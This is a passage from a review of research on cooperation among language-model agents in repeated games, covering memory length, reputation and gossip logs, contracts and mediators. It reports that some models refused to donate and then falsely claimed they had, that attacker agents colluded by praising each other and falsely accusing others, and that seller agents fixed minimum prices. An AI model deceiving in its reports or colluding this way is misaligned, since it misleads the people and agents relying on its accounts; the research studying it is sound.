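About 98% of the forward-looking samples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. It may even have learned to answer "A0", which meant cooperation in three of the games. But in the Traveler's Dilemma, "A0" was the lowest claim and "A3" the cooperative one. The improvement there is the best evidence that the training taught something more general, though 12% to 25% of runs still collapsed at some history lengths.

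The further-trained model played only against copies of itself, so we can't tell from these results whether it learned to weigh the future or learned to cooperate with anyone, including a defector.

### How far the result extends

Because the agents were copies of the same model, it is hard to say what would happen between different agents. If a model reacts strongly to old defections, so does its copy, and the two can easily get stuck defecting. A more forgiving partner might break the cycle. The tests with unequal histories varied what agents could see but still used one model at a time.

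Three runs per condition were also too few to give reliable averages in some cases. In the main experiment, GPT-OSS-20B contributed 5% of the time in the Public Goods Game with 80 rounds of history. When the researchers repeated this condition for the test of mixed groups, the average was 21%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The largest declines in cooperation are probably real because they appear across several models and history lengths, but small differences are weak evidence of an effect.

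The prompt asked agents to pursue long-term reward and reminded them that others might respond. These instructions encouraged cooperation, which makes its decline more striking. The cooperation at short history lengths may also depend on them.

Hishiki and colleagues provide the closest replication, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the experiment described earlier, they gave each agent a personality, with scores for traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. They also ran a version without personalities:

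| Past encounters shown per neighbour | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

More memory reduced cooperation in both versions, but the steep early collapse depended on the personalities. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that a few distrustful agents triggered the collapse. Agents with no records could still see what their neighbours were currently doing. The researchers also found that agents wrote about the past more negatively as their records grew, even in the first 30 of 500 steps. These results all come from one model, because the researchers removed their experiments with a second model pending further checks.

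*CoopEval* (2026), a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, found a more limited effect. Agents that relied on reputation cooperated more when they were shown less history, but the amount of history made no difference when the same players repeated a game. None of these experiments used the most capable models of late 2026, which may use long histories better.

A larger limitation is that the main models were not trained to play these games. Their behavior came from other training, and they received the history as text. Agents that learn from reward can learn how to use the history. A longer history helped Ren and Zeng's agents, and it helped Son and colleagues' agents when they could identify their opponents. The decline in *The Memory Curse* therefore shows how certain language models respond to a long transcript, but not that long memory harms cooperation in general.

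### Forgetting, summarising and forgiving

A simple remedy is to show agents less of the game's history. With GPT-OSS-20B in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cutting the history from 80 rounds to two raised cooperation from 21% to 92%. But agents that see only two rounds lose the advantage that Stewart and Plotkin identified, because they can't tell a partner that cheats occasionally from one that has made a single mistake.

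Suppose an honest partner defects by mistake in 5% of rounds, while a cheat defects on purpose in 20%. The table shows how often three rules would have an agent punishing each of them, if their defections come at random and don't depend on how the agent treats them:

| The agent punishes if it sees | Honest partner | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Any defection in the last 2 rounds | 10% of the time | 36% |
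| Any defection in the last 80 rounds | 98% | Almost always |
| At least 10 defections in the last 80 rounds | 0.7% | 97% |

An agent that reacts to any defection it remembers does better with a short memory, because almost everyone makes a mistake over 80 rounds, but an agent that counts defections and tolerates a few does much better with a long one. This may be why longer memory helps in Stewart and Plotkin's theory and hurts many language models. The theory includes strategies that use a long record well, while the models often treat old defections as a reason to keep defecting.

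Counting defections also makes the agent slow to react when a partner changes. If an honest partner starts cheating, the agent takes about 40 rounds on average to see ten defections in its last 80 rounds. A cheat that reforms must wait about as long to be forgiven. Giving recent rounds more weight would shorten both delays but make mistakes more harmful. A generous version of tit-for-tat avoids the long wait by forgiving some defections immediately, while still remembering them.

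Designers could give a language model such a count instead of the transcript, or retrieve only the rounds relevant to the current decision. *The Memory Curse* leaves selective forgetting, summaries and retrieval to future work, so the evidence for curated memory still mostly shows that shortening the history helps.

One experiment suggests that deleting records late in a game may have little effect. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues had four OpenAI and Google models play 20 rounds against a script that always defects. From round 14, they removed the script's defections from some agents' histories and showed others only the last three or seven rounds. Average cooperation fell by 4 to 7 percentage points in every group.

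Monoli and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the agents' defection had become entrenched. But cooperation also fell by 5 points in the control group, whose records they left alone. Half the agents in each group had no access to the history, so there was nothing to remove, yet their cooperation still fell by 1 to 6 points, depending on the group. Differences of this size are probably noise. There was also no cooperation to restore, because defecting is the best response to a script that never cooperates.

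Some agents wrote reflections on their strategy, which stayed in their prompts after the records of the game were deleted. Cooperation fell by 8 points among these agents and by 3 among agents that wrote none. The gap was about as large in the control group, so the deletion did not cause it, but the reflections may have preserved old conclusions. A designer who wants an agent to forgive may therefore have to edit its reflections as well as its record of the game.

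## Whether reputation and enforceable agreements can replace private memory

Designers could avoid the problems of long private memories by using public records or binding agreements. A public record lets any agent look up how a co-player has treated others. Binding agreements can make cooperation rewarding within a single round, so agents don't need to know how their co-players behaved before.

A public record also shortens the wait for punishment. With a discount factor of 0.9, private memory could sustain cooperation with at most six co-players, because an agent meets a co-player it has cheated again only after dealing with all the others. If every co-player can read about the cheating and acts on it, the next co-player can punish the agent. A discount factor of 0.5 is then enough for any number of co-players.

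### Seeing a few of the others' games

Baker's agents learned to track reputations in their recurrent state, but they watched every game themselves. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) gave agents in Clean Up an additional reward for having a good reputation. The agents learned to take turns at cleaning, and groups of people playing the same game showed a similar pattern. McKee and colleagues were modelling a motive that people already have, so their result doesn't show that self-interested agents would come to care about reputation.

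*Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) varied what agents could see without changing the reward. In each round, each of 30 agents chose a partner, which could not refuse, and played a Prisoner's Dilemma with it. Each agent remembered only the last action it knew each other agent had taken, and used these memories to choose partners and decide whether to cooperate.

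When agents knew only how others had treated them, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The share rose above 40% when both partners, not just the one that had chosen, updated their partner choices after a game. Leung and colleagues then let one randomly selected agent watch each game, so each agent observed an average of one extra game per round. Mutual cooperation eventually exceeded 90%, though it was about 85% in a population of 50, where adding a second observer raised it above 90%.

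Agents without observers chose an average of only 1.5 different partners per episode, so they knew little about the alternatives when a familiar partner changed its behaviour. With observers, they chose 4.3. Tit-for-tat players then became common, and defecting was no longer advantageous.

This population had no public record, and each agent still kept a private memory with one entry per co-player. The experiment therefore shows that agents benefit from information about other agents' games, but not that they can do without private memory.

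### Gossip between agents that never meet again

In the main game of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), nine language-model agents met in pairs, and no pair met twice, so private memories had little use. One agent, the donor, could pay 1 unit to give the other agent, the recipient, 5 units. Only the recipient saw what the donor did. In the ALIGN system, the recipient then posted a message about the donor to a permanent public log, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors could consult both this log and their own past experience.

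Agents alternated between the two roles. If donating costs $c$ and brings the recipient $b$, an agent that always donates, and receives donations in return, has an expected total of

$$-c + \gamma b - \gamma^2 c + \gamma^3 b - \cdots = \frac{\gamma b - c}{1-\gamma^2}$$

If others never donate again to an agent reported for refusing, refusing is worth 0. Donating is therefore at least as good when $\gamma \geq c/b$, which is 0.2 in this game. Without the log, future donors cannot know what the agent did, so an agent that donates loses 1 and gains nothing in return.

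The table shows how often agents donated. In the first two columns, the researchers told agents in the prompt that the game would continue indefinitely, but stopped it after 36 rounds. In the third, the agents knew when it would end.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% |
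| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |

Gossip increased donations with every model, and the last column helps to explain why. A donor in the final round has no reputation left to protect, so it has no reason to give. If everyone expects that, the donor in the round before has no reason either, and so on back to the start. Most models stopped donating, which suggests that they had been donating to earn future rewards. GPT-4o mini hardly changed, so its cooperation is poor evidence that reputation was working.

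DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning also responded to the discount factor as the formula predicts. It never donated at 0.1, donated 80% of the time at 0.5, and always donated at 0.99.

The results carried over to some other games. In a market with six sellers and six buyers, sellers could save money by supplying poor goods. When buyers could post reviews, the share of high-quality goods rose from 11% to 99% with the same DeepSeek model. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with changing partners, however, Llama 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time even with gossip. Kimi-K2 agents earned nothing in an investment game with or without gossip.

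In the most relevant test, Zhu and colleagues removed the agents' stored reflections and left them with only the public log and their current observations. Six of the eight models still donated at least 97% of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which donated more than before. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B stopped donating altogether. A public log can therefore largely replace private memory for some models, at least when partners never meet again.

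### False reports and new names

Public records can be wrong. Even without attackers, recipients sometimes praised donors that had given nothing or accused donors that had given. Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, partly by checking accusations against their own experience. Private memory therefore remains useful alongside a public record, because an agent without it has less to check the record against.

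Letting donors post their own accounts reduced donations more, from 69% to 0% with Qwen3-235B, from 94% to 15% with Llama 4 Maverick and from 73% to 22% with Kimi-K2. These agents often refused to donate and then claimed to have donated. Zhu and colleagues correctly conclude that gossip still supports cooperation with most models, but failure with three of the eight models would be a serious weakness in an open marketplace.

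Agents also need to agree on what a report means. When recipients could post only a 0 or a 1, o4-mini agents donated 20% of the time, which rose to 99% once the prompt defined 1 as approval.

Even an accurate record can be useless if agents can change their names. Suppose agents cooperate with any new name in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that defects and then takes a new name earns 4 every round, instead of the 2 it would earn by cooperating under a lasting name. A charge of more than 2 for each new name would remove the advantage. Agents could instead defect once against every newcomer, but this would also hurt honest newcomers. The agents in ALIGN kept their names throughout, so its results depend on someone preventing name changes.

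### How contracts and mediators change the incentive

*CoopEval* compares reputation with three other mechanisms: repeated play with the same partner, contracts and mediators. Repetition and reputation reduce an agent's later rewards if it defects, while contracts and mediators change which action is best for it now.

A contract in *CoopEval* attaches a payment to each action. Suppose two agents agree that anyone who defects pays the other 3. The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes:

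| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent defects** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A lone defector gets 4 but pays 3, and a lone cooperator loses 2 but receives 3. If both defect, the payments cancel. Cooperating is now better by 1 whatever the co-player does, and any payment above 2 would also have made it the better choice. The payments add no reward to the game, because whatever one agent pays, the other receives.

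Giving each agent a weight of $1/2$ on its co-player's reward produces the same payoffs. A payment of $x$ has the same effect on this game as a weight of $x/6$. But here the agents have to accept the change. In *CoopEval*, each agent proposed a contract, the agents voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

A *mediator* is a program that acts for any agent that delegates its choice. Its rule is public, and the agents chose it by the same sort of vote. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, but defects for an agent that delegates alone. The first agent's payoffs are then:

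| Agent's choice | Co-player delegates | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Cooperate** | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it beats defecting if the co-player delegates too. This depends on the mediator's rule, because a mediator that cooperated for a lone delegator would leave that agent open to exploitation. Neither mechanism requires agents to remember earlier rounds.

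*CoopEval* proves that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, provided, for repetition and reputation, that play is likely enough to continue. But everyone defecting and rejecting every contract is still an equilibrium, so the proof cannot show which mechanism will work best in practice.

### Four mechanisms compared

The experiments used the same four games as *The Memory Curse*. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompt told them to maximise their own points. For repetition and reputation, they saw three past rounds and knew there was an 80% chance of another round. The models made more than 50,000 decisions, mostly in games that mixed different models.

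The table converts the average payoffs to a common scale, where 0% is what agents earn if all defect and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
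| Reputation, also partners' partners | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 69% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Cooperation weakened considerably when agents changed partners every round. In the Traveler's Dilemma, reputation did no better than having no mechanism. Agents did worse when they could see the records of their partner's former partners. In theory, this information should help, because it shows whether the partner defected without provocation or was punishing a defector.

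The agents also did little to reward good records. Under reputation, they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. A longer expected future did not help either, although it should make a reputation more valuable. When agents saw only their partner's own games, the average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 1.07 to 0.64 on the scale used here as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%.

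Differences between the experiments may explain why gossip succeeded in ALIGN but reputation did poorly in *CoopEval*. A donation in ALIGN gave the recipient five times what the donor gave up, while the ratio in *CoopEval*'s Prisoner's Dilemma was two. Recipients in ALIGN also posted judgements, whereas *CoopEval* gave its agents only records to interpret. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that reputation may have done poorly because agents had no way to agree on a norm for reading those records. He also cautions that *CoopEval* compared particular versions of each mechanism, so another version of reputation might rank higher.

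Contracts and mediation worked best with the more capable models. Under mediation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 86% on the common scale, but GPT-4o averaged 24%. GPT-4o sometimes concluded that delegating was its best choice but still randomised to remain unpredictable.

A high average under contracts can reflect an unequal division. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114%. An agent can exceed 100% by collecting payments or by defecting against cooperators, both of which leave its partners with less than if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85 points in the Public Goods Game, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed, though its results varied widely between runs.

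The ranking also depends on the kind of problem. In Stag Hunt, where an agent has no reason to defect if it expects its partner to cooperate, the order nearly reversed. Agents averaged 4.96 out of 5 with the simpler form of reputation and 4.33 with contracts. Reputation seems to be enough to reassure a willing partner, but less effective when agents can gain by cheating.

*CoopEval* also simulates what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. The average rose to at least 99% under repetition, mediation and contracts, and fell to 2% without a mechanism. This is encouraging, but the simulation only changed how common the six existing players were and did not let anyone develop a new agent to exploit the others.

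### Who enforces the agreement

In *CoopEval*, the program running the game transferred the payments automatically. Outside such a game, somebody has to observe what the agents did and collect the money. Defecting gains 2 before the payment. If a defector pays 3 with probability $q$, its expected payment is $3q$, so cooperation is worthwhile only if $q$ is above two thirds. Raising the payment would allow weaker enforcement, but it would also make a mistaken penalty more costly.

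Enforcement can also support harmful cooperation. The sellers in Anthropic's market experiment agreed on minimum prices though they had no way to bind one another, and an enforceable contract would have made their agreement harder to break. Tewolde therefore argues that tests of these mechanisms should examine who benefits and who loses, including people outside the agreement.

### Whether a designed institution is a hard-coded outcome

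Researchers designed each of these mechanisms. Zhu and colleagues supplied the log, the five tones and the requirement to post, while *CoopEval* supplied the voting procedure and made signed contracts binding. A critic could say that they simply built cooperation into the rules instead of the reward, since the contract worked out above produces the same payoffs as a shared reward.

One reply is that people rely on designed institutions too. Tewolde compares reputation to seller ratings in online marketplaces, and contracts to an agreement among roommates that whoever leaves a mess pays for the next cleaning. We would not normally say that a seller who delivers on time to avoid bad reviews is only pretending to cooperate.

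This is a good answer to the complaint that such cooperation is fake, but a weaker one to the complaint that the agents did not produce it themselves. Unlike people, these agents did not create the institutions they live under.

The designers still determined less than they would have by sharing rewards, because an agent trained on a shared reward cannot refuse it. In *CoopEval*, the designers made binding agreements possible, but the agents wrote the contracts and could decline to sign them. Their proposals often failed. In the Public Goods Game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. In the Trust Game, the success rate was only 50% to 67% for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 83%.

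A harder test would leave out the enforcement and start agents with an ordinary social dilemma and a way to transfer rewards. They could choose to reward one agent for keeping a record or collecting fines. Success would show that the agents could set up such an institution and keep it running without a designer, though not that they had invented it, because language models learn about courts and credit ratings from their training text.
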